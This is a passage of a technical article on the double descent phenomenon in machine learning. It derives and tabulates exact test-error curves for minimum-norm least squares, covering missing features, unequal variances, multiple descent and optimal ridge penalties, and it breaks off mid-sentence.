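# Double descent in model size and training time: what has been derived exactly and what has only been observed

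## The two error curves and what counts as solving one

In double descent, the error of a statistical or machine-learning model on new data falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The same pattern can appear as a model of fixed size trains for longer. Textbook statistics explains the first fall and the rise. The second fall drew wide attention because large neural networks are often in that part of the curve. Mathematicians and physicists have calculated the whole curve for some simple models, but for deep networks they have mostly measured it.

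### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

A learning problem starts with n training examples, each pairing an input x (a list of numbers) with a label y. The learner chooses a function f from some family, usually the one with the smallest training error, which is the average of a loss such as (f(x) − y)² over the n examples. The test error, or generalisation error, is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. If the labels contain noise of variance σ² that no function can predict, the test error under squared loss cannot fall below σ². Many formulas therefore give the excess risk, which is the test error minus σ².

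A model overfits when it fits accidents of the training sample and so predicts new data less well. In the classical picture, small models miss real structure and large ones fit noise, so the curve of test error against model size is U-shaped, with its minimum in between. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's conclusion that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". But deep-learning practitioners build networks large enough to reach zero training error easily, and these often predict new data well.

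### Model size, training time and sample size

Model-wise double descent is the fall, rise and second fall of the test error as the number of parameters grows and the data stay fixed. The peak is usually at or near the interpolation threshold, the model size at which the learner can first fit the training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues showed this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. The error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then fell below its earlier minimum. When they trained both layers on 4,000 images, with one output for each of the ten digits, the threshold was near 40,000 parameters, the number of images times the number of outputs, so the number of parameters at the peak does not always equal the number of samples.

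The epoch-wise double descent curve plots error against training time, measured in epochs (passes through the training data), with the model and the data fixed. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reported this curve in deep networks and proposed linking it to the model-wise curve through "effective model complexity", the largest number of samples that a whole training procedure can fit to near-zero training error.

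Sample-wise descent is the corresponding curve as the number of examples grows and the model stays fixed. On this curve, more data can increase the test error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) considers a linear model with 1,000 inputs, true weights of length 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. Its large-dimension formula gives a test error, noise included, of 0.52 with 500 examples, 0.20 with 900, 1.01 with 990 and 0.02 with 2,000, so going from 900 to 990 examples makes the error about five times larger. Older literature calls this peak "peaking", and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) warns against confusing it with the peak in curves over the number of features.

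### Two hundred samples and three model sizes

Linear regression is enough to introduce the remaining terms. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of p inputs plus noise of variance σ². The inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the true weights β have squared length r². The learner has n = 200 samples, whose inputs form a 200 × p matrix X, and chooses weights b to make Xb close to the labels y.

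With p = 100 there are more equations than unknowns. Noisy labels rule out an exact fit, and least squares finds the one weight vector with the smallest squared error. With p = 200 exactly one weight vector fits everything. With p = 400 infinitely many do, so we need a rule for choosing one. The usual choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. For example, (2, 0) and (1, 1) both solve the single equation b₁ + b₂ = 2, with squared lengths 4 and 2, and (1, 1) is the shortest of all solutions. Adding two more inputs in the same way gives b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ = 2, whose shortest solution is (½, ½, ½, ½), with squared length 1, so the extra parameters let the learner fit the same data with smaller weights.

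Gradient descent that starts from zero weights finds the shortest least-squares solution, even without an explicit constraint on length. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the short proof. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span. The shortest least-squares solution is the only one in that space.

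Suppose we keep the 200 inputs fixed and redraw the noise in the labels many times. The bias is the squared distance between the average fitted weights and the true weights. The variance is the average squared distance between the fitted weights and their own average. For these inputs, the bias and variance add up to the excess risk. The formulas of Hastie and colleagues give the following values for three separate problems in which the true rule uses all p input variables.

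| Parameters p | p/n | Exact fits | Bias | Variance | Excess risk (noise excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | none | 0 | σ² | σ² |
| 200 | 1 | one | 0 | no finite limit | no finite limit |
| 400 | 2 | infinitely many | r²/2 | σ² | r²/2 + σ² |

At p = 400 the samples span only half of the possible directions, so the learner misses half of the squared length of β. The variance has fallen back to its value at p = 100. Nakkiran divides the same total differently, by redrawing the inputs along with the noise, which makes the bias at p = 400 r²/4 and the variance r²/4 + σ². Both conventions are in use, so calling part of an error "variance" is ambiguous unless the convention is given.

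The high error at p = 200 comes from directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. Let s be the variance of the training inputs along one such direction (an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n). Least squares divides by s to recover the weight, so the noise in that weight has variance σ²/(ns). With s = 0.0001 and n = 200, a single direction contributes a variance of 50σ². In the limit of large matrices, the smallest nonzero s approaches zero only near p = n. It is about 0.09 when p is half of n and about 0.17 when p is twice n.

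A ridge penalty reduces the effect. The learner minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty, so it divides by s + λ instead of s. With λ = 0.1, the noise in the weak direction shrinks about a thousandfold, which lowers the variance, but the recovered weight also shrinks to a thousandth of its true value, which adds bias. Along a direction with s = 1, the learner still keeps 91% of the weight.

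Stopping training early has a similar effect. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so training follows a differential equation in time t. If the loss is half the average squared error and the weights start at zero, the gap between the current and final weight along a direction shrinks as e^(−st). At t = 10, the weight along the direction with s = 1 has almost reached its final value, while the weight along the direction with s = 0.0001 has reached only 0.1% of its final value, the same fraction that a ridge penalty of 0.1 keeps. The second weight takes until t = 10,000 to reach 63%, and by then it has picked up most of its noise.

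The values in the table are exact only in the proportional limit, where samples, input dimension and parameters all go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed, as when 200 samples and 400 parameters become 2,000 and 4,000. In this limit, random differences between datasets average out, and the error converges to one value for each ratio. Classical theory instead fixes p, for example at 100, while n grows, so p/n goes to zero and the theory doesn't describe the threshold. The limiting formulas are still a good guide at moderate sizes, and closely match Nakkiran's simulations with 1,000 inputs.

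### From 1989 to the name

The peak was known long before it became famous. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989, when Vallet and co-authors trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and plotted the error against the number of examples. Opper and co-authors gave the first theory in 1990. They proved that, in particular settings with infinitely many inputs, the classifier improves as soon as the ratio of examples to inputs moves away from 1 in either direction.

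Theorists studied training time almost from the start. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, presented in 1990, solved a linear neuron that learns from a "teacher" with known weights, and tracked its error throughout training. Write α for the ratio of examples to inputs. Without noise, the final error is 1 − α for α below 1 and zero above. The time needed to reach it grows as 1/(1 − √α)², so learning is slowest at α = 1, where there are first enough examples to bring the final error to zero. When they added noise to the weight updates (not to the labels), the error diverged as α fell towards 1. Krogh and Hertz (1992), in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, studied a teacher that makes errors. The test error then began to rise after a finite training time, and weight decay, the neural-network name for a ridge penalty, suppressed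 the rise. Later in the decade, Bos and Opper, in *Dynamics of Training*, calculated a full training process step by step and described early stopping exactly.

In other early work, Skurichina and Duin found in 1998 that adding purely random features to the inputs could improve a classifier at the peak. In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data, and the curves closely resemble the modern ones. The linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin between classes, showed no peak in the same experiments, so the peak depends on the learning rule as well as on the data.

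Belkin and colleagues named the pattern in a paper posted in December 2018 and published in 2019, and added examples from two-layer networks, random forests and boosting. They suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked it because classical statistics works with small fixed sets of features, because regularisation and early stopping flatten the peak, and because the peak is narrow enough to miss. Loog and colleagues wrote their letter in reply to that suggestion. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) points out, however, that in most of the older curves the test error does not descend before the first peak, so these are not double descents in the full sense. The same is true of the table above, where the excess risk below the threshold is σ²(p/n)/(1 − p/n), which only rises with p.

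### Four levels of support

Results on double descent differ in how firmly they stand, and the literature often uses the word "explained" for all of them.

A proved theorem is the firmest kind of solution. Hastie and colleagues assume independent inputs with mean zero, variance one and slightly more than four finite moments, and a true weight vector of fixed length. They prove that the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator converges, with probability one, to the formula behind the table. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, prove their formula for each fixed λ above zero as the sizes go to infinity, and then let λ shrink to zero. Their theorem doesn't cover the minimum-norm interpolator, which requires λ to go to zero first, at finite size. They conjecture that both orders give the same answer, which would extend the formula to the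 interpolator, but they leave the proof to later work.

An exact calculation may also rest on stated but unproved assumptions. Statistical physicists often use the replica method, which computes with a whole number of copies of a system and then lets that number go to zero, usually without a proof that this step is valid. Nakkiran gives a small example from linear regression, where the variance depends on the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. One new sample raises that trace by a fraction whose denominator is random. Nakkiran replaces the denominator by its average, treats the number of samples as continuous, and solves the resulting differential equation. The solution is q/(1 − q), where q is the ratio of samples to inputs, and the rigorous proof gives the same result. Such calculations have a good record in this field, and simulations can support them further, but the formula alone can't be used to check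 whether the assumptions hold in a new setting.

An upper bound on the error does not give the error curve. Belkin and colleagues prove that, for noiseless labels, the largest error of any interpolating function is below a quantity that shrinks with more examples and grows with the function's norm, a measure of its roughness. In their experiments the norm falls as the model grows past the threshold, so the bound makes a second descent plausible. It does not give the peak's location or height, and the true error may be far below it. Because a bound can rise while the error falls, older worst-case bounds that grow with a model's capacity do not contradict double descent, as *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* observes.

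Experiments can test networks that no calculation covers, and one good counterexample can refute a general claim. But experiments directly establish only how particular models behave with particular datasets and training recipes, and the results can depend on these choices. For instance, adding label noise (deliberate random errors in the training labels) can turn a flat stretch of the curve into a peak.

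Distinguishing these levels shows how two seemingly conflicting statements can both be right. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that double descent "can also be understood", citing a linear model and PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the test error using the training error and a measure of how compressible the trained model is. Nakkiran and colleagues had called the mechanism in deep networks "an important open question". The curve has been proved for the linear model, and the bounds apply to real networks but don't determine the shape of their error curves. Neither derives the curve measured in a deep network. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a review, still describes the theory of how large networks learn and generalise as incomplete.

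Whether a result covers model size or training time matters as much as its level. The theorem of Hastie and colleagues applies to least squares after training has converged. It does not give the epoch-wise curve, even for least squares, because that curve requires the error at every time t.

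## Least squares with features of equal variance

Linear regression on independent features of equal variance is the simplest model with a fully proved model-wise curve. The setting is the same as for the earlier table, with p features and n samples, and b now stands for the minimum-norm least-squares solution. The curve depends on the ratio γ = p/n, the squared length r² of the true weights β, and the noise variance σ². Because the features are uncorrelated and have variance one, the excess risk of b is its squared distance from the true weights, ‖b − β‖².

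The labels satisfy y = Xβ + ε, where ε contains the n noise values. The minimum-norm solution is X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, and substituting the labels gives

b = X⁺Xβ + X⁺ε.

The first term is the solution the learner would find from noiseless labels, and the second is the learner's response to the noise alone. The second term averages to zero over the noise, so the bias comes entirely from the first term and the variance entirely from the second.

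### The bias

The n rows of X span a subspace of the p-dimensional space of weights, and X⁺X projects β onto that subspace. When p is at most n, the rows span the whole space, so the projection leaves β unchanged and the bias is zero. When p exceeds n, the subspace has n dimensions, and the minimum-norm solution omits the part of β orthogonal to it.

For Gaussian inputs, a symmetry argument from Hastie and colleagues gives the size of the loss. Rotating the inputs doesn't change their distribution, so the subspace is equally likely to point in any direction, and the average loss depends on β only through its length. We can therefore place β along each of the p coordinate axes in turn and average the results. The squared lengths of the projections of the p unit vectors add up to the trace of the projection matrix, which equals its dimension, n. Each axis keeps a fraction n/p on average, and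 the learner loses the rest:

bias = r²(1 − n/p) = r²(1 − 1/γ).

With one sample and two features, for example, the sample points at a random angle θ to β. The learner recovers a fraction cos²θ of β's squared length, and this fraction averages one half.

Other input distributions lack this exact symmetry, so Hastie and colleagues write the bias as the limit of a ridge-type expression as its penalty shrinks to zero. A random matrix theorem gives the large-size limit for each fixed penalty, and they then exchange the two limits. The exchange is valid because the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX/n stay away from zero whenever γ differs from 1.

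### The variance

Adding up the noise variance σ²/(ns) from every direction that the data cover gives

variance = (σ²/n) × (sum of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues s of XᵀX/n).

Below the threshold there are p such eigenvalues, so the variance is σ²γ times the average of 1/s. If the sample reproduced the true variance of the inputs in every direction, each s would equal 1 and the variance would be σ²γ. Real samples deviate from this. In the proportional limit, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², which is 0.09 to 2.91 at γ = 0.5 and 0.003 to 3.80 at γ = 0.9.

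The average of 1/s follows without an integral. Let S(z) be the average of 1/(s − z) over the eigenvalues. In the form used by Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design*, the law is a quadratic equation for S, which for features of variance one becomes

γzS² + (z + γ − 1)S + 1 = 0.

At z = 0 the first term vanishes and S = 1/(1 − γ). So the average of 1/s is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9, although the average of s is 1 in both cases. Multiplying by σ²γ gives a variance of σ²γ/(1 − γ).

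Above the threshold, XᵀX has n nonzero eigenvalues, which are also the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. We can treat XXᵀ/p as the covariance matrix of a problem with samples and features swapped, so that the ratio is 1/γ instead of γ. The same calculation then gives σ²(1/γ)/(1 − 1/γ) = σ²/(γ − 1).

### The risk curve

Together these results form the theorem of Hastie and colleagues. With the noise excluded,

excess risk = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

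excess risk = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Meyer and colleagues include the noise in the error, so their formula below the threshold is σ²/(1 − γ), which gives the same curve shifted up by σ². The next table uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1. Its last column gives the average squared length of the fitted weights, which Hastie and colleagues show is r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it.

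| γ = p/n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk (noise excluded) | Squared length of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.23 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.33 | 4.08 | 1.58 |
| no limit | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

As γ increases past the threshold, the bias rises and the variance falls. If r is larger than σ, the excess risk has a local minimum of 2rσ − σ² at γ = r/(r − σ), which is about 1.81 here. It then rises towards r², the excess risk of always predicting zero. In this example, the fitted model is worse than predicting zero for every γ between 5/6 and 5/4. If r is no larger than σ, there is no local minimum. The excess risk falls towards r² but stays above it, so no overparameterised model in this setting beats predicting zero.

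Unlike double descent curves seen in practice, this curve has no first descent, and its best model is always underparameterised. With these numbers, any model with fewer than about 0.78 features per sample beats the best one past the threshold. Both differences follow from the assumption that the true rule uses exactly the features that the learner has. A small model never leaves out anything relevant, so it has no bias for extra features to remove. Each value of γ also belongs to a different problem, in which the same r² is divided among a different number of weights. A first descent needs relevant features that the learner lacks, which the next section adds.

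The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits the formula to the minimum-norm solution of the equal-variance linear model, and warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

### Why the peak is at p = n

The peak comes from the smallest eigenvalues, which approach zero only near p = n. At γ = 1, about 6% of the eigenvalues s are below 0.01. Each of these multiplies the noise variance by more than 100, and the average of 1/s is infinite.

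*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) applies a theorem about matrices to the singular values of X, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. The theorem shows why these eigenvalues shrink below the threshold and grow above it. As columns are added to X, its smallest singular value never rises while p is below n, and never falls once p has reached n. Below the threshold, this value is the minimum length of Xv over weight vectors v of length one. A new feature allows more choices of v, so the minimum can only stay the same or fall. Above the threshold, it is the minimum length of Xᵀu over vectors u of length one with an entry for each sample. A new feature adds a squared term to the squared length of Xᵀu for every u, so the minimum can only stay the same or rise.

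The full theorem orders all the singular values in this way, so for any fixed set of samples, each extra feature increases the variance up to p = n and cannot increase it afterwards. This result does not assume random inputs or a large-size limit, but it gives only the direction of the change. Calculating the height of the peak still requires the eigenvalue distribution.

Nakkiran explains the small eigenvalues by considering the effect of adding one sample. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 999 samples, and that each sample lies along its own coordinate axis with length 1,000. Every nonzero singular value of X is then 1,000. The 1,000th sample is an ordinary Gaussian vector, and only one of its coordinates, g, lies outside the space spanned by the other samples. Adding it lowers the smallest nonzero singular value from 1,000 to at most |g|, which is usually less than one. The new sample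 provides information about the last unknown direction only through this small coordinate, so fitting its label greatly amplifies the noise.

Without label noise (σ² = 0), the formula gives no peak. The risk is zero up to γ = 1 and rises smoothly afterwards. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* that the excess risk multiplied by |γ − 1| tends to σ² as γ approaches 1 from either side. Near the threshold, therefore, the strength of the signal hardly affects the risk, and the peak has the same shape on both sides. The squared length of b obeys the same limit, because the noise adds exactly the same amount to it as to the risk. In their simulations with 128 features and noise of standard deviation 0.3, risk and length rose and fell together around n = p.

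Beyond the threshold, adding features usually shortens the solution, as in the earlier example with two and four weights. For fixed labels, it never lengthens the solution, because weights that fit the data with p features still fit them with p + 1 if the new weight is zero. Between γ = 1.1 and γ = 4 in the table, the squared length drops by about 13, of which 9.7 is fitted noise and 3.3 is signal. Losing fitted noise lowers the risk, but losing signal raises it, which is why the descent ends.

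Sun and colleagues show that when labels are noiseless and there are fewer samples than features, the excess risk equals r² minus the squared length of b, so a shorter solution has a higher excess risk.

### Exact results for finite samples

For Gaussian features the average risk has an exact formula at any size. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved it for all p, extending a calculation by Breiman and Freedman from 1983 that stopped at p = n. Their version includes the noise and allows for missing features. With σ² subtracted and no features missing, it becomes

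average excess risk = σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2,

average excess risk = r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2,

and it is infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1.

The bias is the same as in the limit, since the symmetry argument holds for matrices of any size. The variance above the threshold depends on how far each sample lies from the space spanned by the other n − 1 samples. The squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared Gaussian variables, one for each direction orthogonal to that space. The average of its reciprocal is 1/(p − n − 1). With only one or two orthogonal directions, distances close to zero are common enough to make the average infinite.

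Again with n = 200, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the exact average for 100 features is 1.01, and the limiting formula gives 1. For 180 features the exact average is 9.47 and the limiting value is 9, and for 220 they are 10.98 and 10.45. The two disagree badly only next to the threshold, as with 198 features, where the exact average is 198 and the limiting value is 99.

Even when the average error is infinite, each training set gives a finite error with probability one. Very large errors are frequent enough that the average over training sets doesn't converge, so Sun and colleagues plot medians in their simulations.

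Away from the threshold, the excess risk varies much less between training sets. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, derived the distribution of the excess risk around its limit, with the label noise averaged out. Below the threshold, the typical deviation shrinks as 1/p. Above it, for fixed true weights β, the deviation shrinks only as 1/√p, because how much of β the samples capture varies by chance. For Gaussian features and the same r² and σ², their formulas give an excess risk of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for 100 features and 200 samples. For 400 features and the same number of samples, they give an excess risk of 3.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

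The peak doesn't require Gaussian or independent features. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proved that label noise contributes at least σ²p/(n + 1 − p) to the average excess risk when p ≤ n, and at least σ²n/(p + 1 − n) when p ≥ n. The proof requires only that the noise variance be at least σ² at every input, that the features have finite second moments and no exact linear dependence, and that X have full rank with probability one. Many polynomial features meet these conditions, as do the outputs of random deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Networks with the piecewise-linear ReLU activation can fail the rank condition.

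At p = n, both bounds equal nσ², so with 200 samples and 200 features the average excess risk is at least 200σ², whatever the features are. In the proportional limit, the bounds equal the variance in the equal-variance theorem. So in this limit, no features that meet Holzmüller's conditions give unpenalised least squares a lower excess risk from label noise than independent features of equal variance do.

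These are lower bounds, so the error may be much higher and may also peak elsewhere. Meyer and colleagues prove that correlation between features does not change the curve below the threshold if a measure of that correlation grows more slowly than the number of features. In a simulation with strongly correlated features produced by a quantum circuit, they found a second peak away from p = n.

### When more data increase the error

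The same formula also applies when p is fixed and n grows. Let q = n/p be the number of samples per feature. The excess risk is r²(1 − q) + σ²q/(1 − q) for q below 1, and σ²/(q − 1) for q above 1. Every point on this curve is for the same problem with the same true weights, unlike the points on the model-wise curve.

This reading includes a first descent if r is larger than σ. With no data, the learner predicts zero and its excess risk is r². The first samples reveal more of β than they add in noise, so the risk falls until q = 1 − σ/r. It then rises to the peak at n = p and afterwards falls towards zero. In the earlier example from Nakkiran, with 1,000 inputs, r = 1 and σ = 0.1, the rise starts at 900 samples. If r is no larger than σ, the limiting risk has no first descent and rises with additional samples until n = p.

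The exact formula shows how large the rise can be. With 200 Gaussian features, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the average excess risk falls from 5 with no data to 3.49 with 110 samples. It is infinite at 199, 200 and 201 samples, and returns below 3.49 only at 259. A learner with 200 samples would therefore do better on average by discarding 90 of them. This is a defect of unpenalised least squares, since a well-chosen ridge penalty would make use of all 200.

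For Gaussian features, the exact formula proves that the average risk can rise with n at fixed p. The limiting theorem alone does not, because it describes sequences of ever larger problems rather than one problem that gains samples. Li and colleagues closed this gap for a wider class of features, which need only independent entries with a finite fourth moment. In their example with 100 features, they computed 95% confidence bands for the risk at each sample size from 1 to 200. For some pairs of sample sizes below 100, the band at the larger size lies entirely above the band at the smaller one, so the extra data raises the risk by more than the risk varies between training sets.

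## Least squares with unequal variances, missing features and a ridge penalty

The equal-variance curve can gain a first descent if the labels depend on many features and the learner is given only some of them, because each added feature then also lets the learner fit more of the signal.

### Missing features

Hastie and colleagues analyse this case for independent features of variance one. Let r² be the squared length of the true weights over all features, seen and unseen, and let κ be the fraction of r² that belongs to the p features the learner sees. The unseen features are independent of the seen ones, so their effect on the labels is the same as that of extra noise with variance r²(1 − κ). The equal-variance formulas still hold if we replace the signal r² by r²κ and the noise variance σ² by σ² + r²(1 − κ). The learner also misses the unseen signal in every test example, which adds r²(1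 − κ) to the risk. With the noise σ² excluded,

excess risk = r²(1 − κ) + [σ² + r²(1 − κ)] γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

excess risk = r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + [σ² + r²(1 − κ)]/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Missing features therefore produce a peak even when the labels contain no noise.

The rest of the shape depends on how quickly κ grows with the number of features. Hastie and colleagues use the example 1 − κ = (1 + γ)^(−a), where a larger a means that the first features carry more of the signal. Differentiating the formula shows that the curve has a first descent only if a is greater than 1 + σ²/r², which is 1.2 for r² = 5 and σ² = 1. With a = 1.5, the excess risk falls slightly, from 5 with no features to 4.93 at γ = 0.1, then rises to the peak and falls to a second minimum of 4.33 near γ = 3.5, so the best model has about 3.5 features per sample. With a = 5, the first minimum is 2.22, near γ = 0.41,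 and the second is higher, at 3.52, so the best model is small.

Hastie and colleagues show that if r > σ and a is small enough, the global minimum lies past the threshold, and that a ≤ 1 + σ²/r² suffices. But for those values of a, the curve has no first descent. A full double descent with a deeper second minimum requires an intermediate a, such as 1.5. Even then, the risk eventually rises again, as it does in the equal-variance case.

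Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, found that unmodelled signal has the same effect in real measurements. They reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature from a few sensors, using the 100 spatial patterns that account for most of the variation. The sensors correspond to samples and the patterns to parameters. Without a penalty, the error could spike near 100 sensors even with noiseless sensors, because real maps also contain weaker patterns outside the 100. When they removed the weaker patterns from the maps and added no noise, 100 or more sensors gave a perfect reconstruction. A ridge-type penalty removed the spike in every configuration they tried.

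### The order in which features arrive

In the paper on weak features that gave the exact finite-sample formula, Belkin and colleagues suppose that D features determine the labels and compare two ways of choosing p of them. The learner either picks p features at random or takes those with the largest true weights first. Their example has D = 100, n = 40, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, and in the best-first case the squared weights fall as 1/j². Their formula gives these average excess risks:

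| Features p | Random choice | Best first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 1.36 | 0.08 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.90 |
| 53 | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Both columns end at the same value because both learners end up using all 100 features. When features are chosen at random, the risk rises from the start, peaks around p = 40 and then falls until all 100 are used, so the largest model is the best. Belkin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever r²/σ² is larger than D/(D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 here, and the actual ratio is 25. When the best features are added first, the risk still descends twice, but its minimum is at 14 features, and the full model's risk is about eight times as high.

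The advantage of the largest model therefore depends on not knowing which features matter. If they are known, leaving out weak features can help even a regularised learner. *Data coarse graining can improve model performance* shows this in a solvable model of ridge regression.

### Unequal variances

Suppose now that the model includes all relevant features but the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let v₁, …, v_p be the variances along the principal directions of the inputs, and let β_i be the true weight along direction i. Below the threshold, the variances don't affect the excess risk, which is still σ²γ/(1 − γ). Stretching an input direction shrinks the corresponding least-squares weight by the same factor, so the predictions stay the same.

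Above the threshold, the minimum-norm rule favours directions with high variance, where a small weight can account for a large part of the labels. Hastie and colleagues describe the effect with a single number c₀, the solution of

1 − 1/γ = average over i of 1/(1 + c₀γv_i).

The equation is easier to interpret after substituting k = 1/(c₀γ), which turns it into

v₁/(v₁ + k) + … + v_p/(v_p + k) = n.

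On average, the learner recovers a fraction v_i/(v_i + k) of the weight along direction i. It therefore learns directions with variance far above k and mostly misses those far below it, and the fractions add up to the number of samples. Let m be the sum of the squares of these fractions. The predicted variance and bias, which add up to the excess risk with the noise excluded, are

variance = σ² m/(n − m),

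bias = n/(n − m) × the sum over i of β_i²v_i (k/(v_i + k))².

If all variances equal one, k = γ − 1 and the formulas reduce to the equal-variance ones. As p falls towards n, k goes to zero and m approaches n, so the variance diverges.

Unlike the theorem for equal variances, this one gives an explicit error bound for finite n and p. With high probability, the true bias and variance differ from the predictions by at most a constant times n^(−1/7). The bound requires that the inputs are linear combinations of independent variables with finite moments, the variances v_i stay between fixed positive limits, and p/n stays away from 1. Hastie and colleagues expect the actual difference to be closer to n^(−1/2).

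The bias depends on which features carry the signal. For example, with 200 samples and 700 features, 100 of them with variance 4 and 600 with variance 0.25, k = 1 and m = 88. The learner recovers 80% of each weight in the high-variance group and 20% in the low-variance group. The bias is 7% of the signal's variance if the whole signal lies in the high-variance group, and 114% if it lies in the low-variance group, which is worse than always predicting zero. With equal variances and the same γ of 3.5, the bias would be 71%.

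Hastie and colleagues find that the curve looks much like the equal-variance one when β has no preferred direction. Its shape can change completely if β aligns with the high-variance directions.

### Many noisy measurements of a few hidden variables

In the paper's main example of alignment, d hidden variables determine the labels. The learner is given only p features, each a different combination of the hidden variables plus its own independent noise of variance one. The features then have variance 1 + p/d in d directions and variance one in the other p − d. The signal lies entirely in the d directions with the larger variance.

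In this model the risk falls steadily beyond the threshold and approaches its minimum as γ goes to infinity. With 20 hidden variables, 400 samples, a signal of variance 1 and noiseless labels, the formula gives a total test error of about 0.051 for 800 features, 0.0081 for 4,000 and 0.0031 for 40,000. Each new feature is another measurement of the same 20 variables, so the measurement noise averages out. With enough features, the learner is in effect estimating 20 unknowns from 400 samples, even though it has far more parameters than data.

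Here the largest model can be best because the features overlap, and extra ones make the existing signal clearer. In the weak-features model, it can be best because each random feature adds its own small share of the signal. Neither benefit lasts if the useful features come first and the later ones contribute little, as in the polynomial example above.

### Curves with more than two descents

The model-wise curve can also have more than one peak. In *Multiple Descent*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) take any sequence of rises and falls beyond the threshold, starting at p = n + 8, and construct independent features for which the excess risk follows that sequence as the learner receives the features one at a time.

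Adding a Gaussian feature with suitably small variance lowers the risk. Adding a feature whose values form three narrow clusters, around −μ, 0 and μ, can raise it. Sometimes all the training values of this feature fall near zero while the test value is near μ. The feature's weight is then poorly determined and is multiplied by a large number in the prediction. Choosing μ and the cluster width suitably can make the average risk rise by any desired amount.

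The proof covers labels that are pure noise, and random true weights if they are small enough. No such design is possible below the threshold (p < n), because adding a feature there can never lower the risk when the learner already has every relevant one, whatever the distribution. Chen and colleagues note that complicated curves are rare in practice, and conclude that the usual shapes reflect how typical data interact with the learning rule.

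Extra peaks can also come from pooling data of different scales. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) studies inputs from several sources, such as hospitals that record the same quantities in different units. The model computes m random linear combinations of the inputs and fits a weight to each. All sources share one true linear rule, and the labels have no noise. With two sources, one scaled down by a large factor, the error peaks near m = n₁, where n₁ is the number of samples from the large-scale source, and again at m = n, the total number of samples.

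Samples with tiny inputs contribute little to the squared loss, so a model with n₁ features is almost at the interpolation threshold for the large-scale source. When m is smaller than the input dimension, the m combinations can't represent the whole rule, and the missing part acts as noise. If the second source has ε times the variance of the first, the first peak has a finite height that grows as 1/√ε as ε shrinks.

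With K sources of widely separated scales and more input dimensions than samples, the error has K peaks. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob simulated four sources with 50, 100, 200 and 250 samples and found peaks near m = 50, 150, 350 and 600, the running totals of the sample counts. They derived the error for Gaussian inputs in the proportional limit. In experiments on images of digits and everyday objects, with labels from an artificial linear rule, the extra peak again appeared near n₁. It also appeared when the sources differed in how quickly their variances decayed instead of in overall scale.

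### What the best ridge penalty can remove

All the peaks so far arise with no penalty, or almost none. For equal variances, Hastie and colleagues show that the limiting risk is lowest at

λ = σ²γ/r²,

so noisier labels and more features per sample call for a stronger penalty. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the excess risk at γ = 1 is then 1.79, where unpenalised least squares has no finite limit. The gain is much smaller elsewhere. At γ = 0.5 the penalty lowers the risk from 1 to 0.74, and at γ = 4 from 4.08 to 4.00.

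Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that the best penalty removes the sample-wise peak for Gaussian inputs of equal variance. Their theorem holds for every true β, every noise level and every finite number of samples and features. The proof is short. The loss sums over samples, so the best total penalty is nλ = pσ²/r², which does not depend on n. At this strength,

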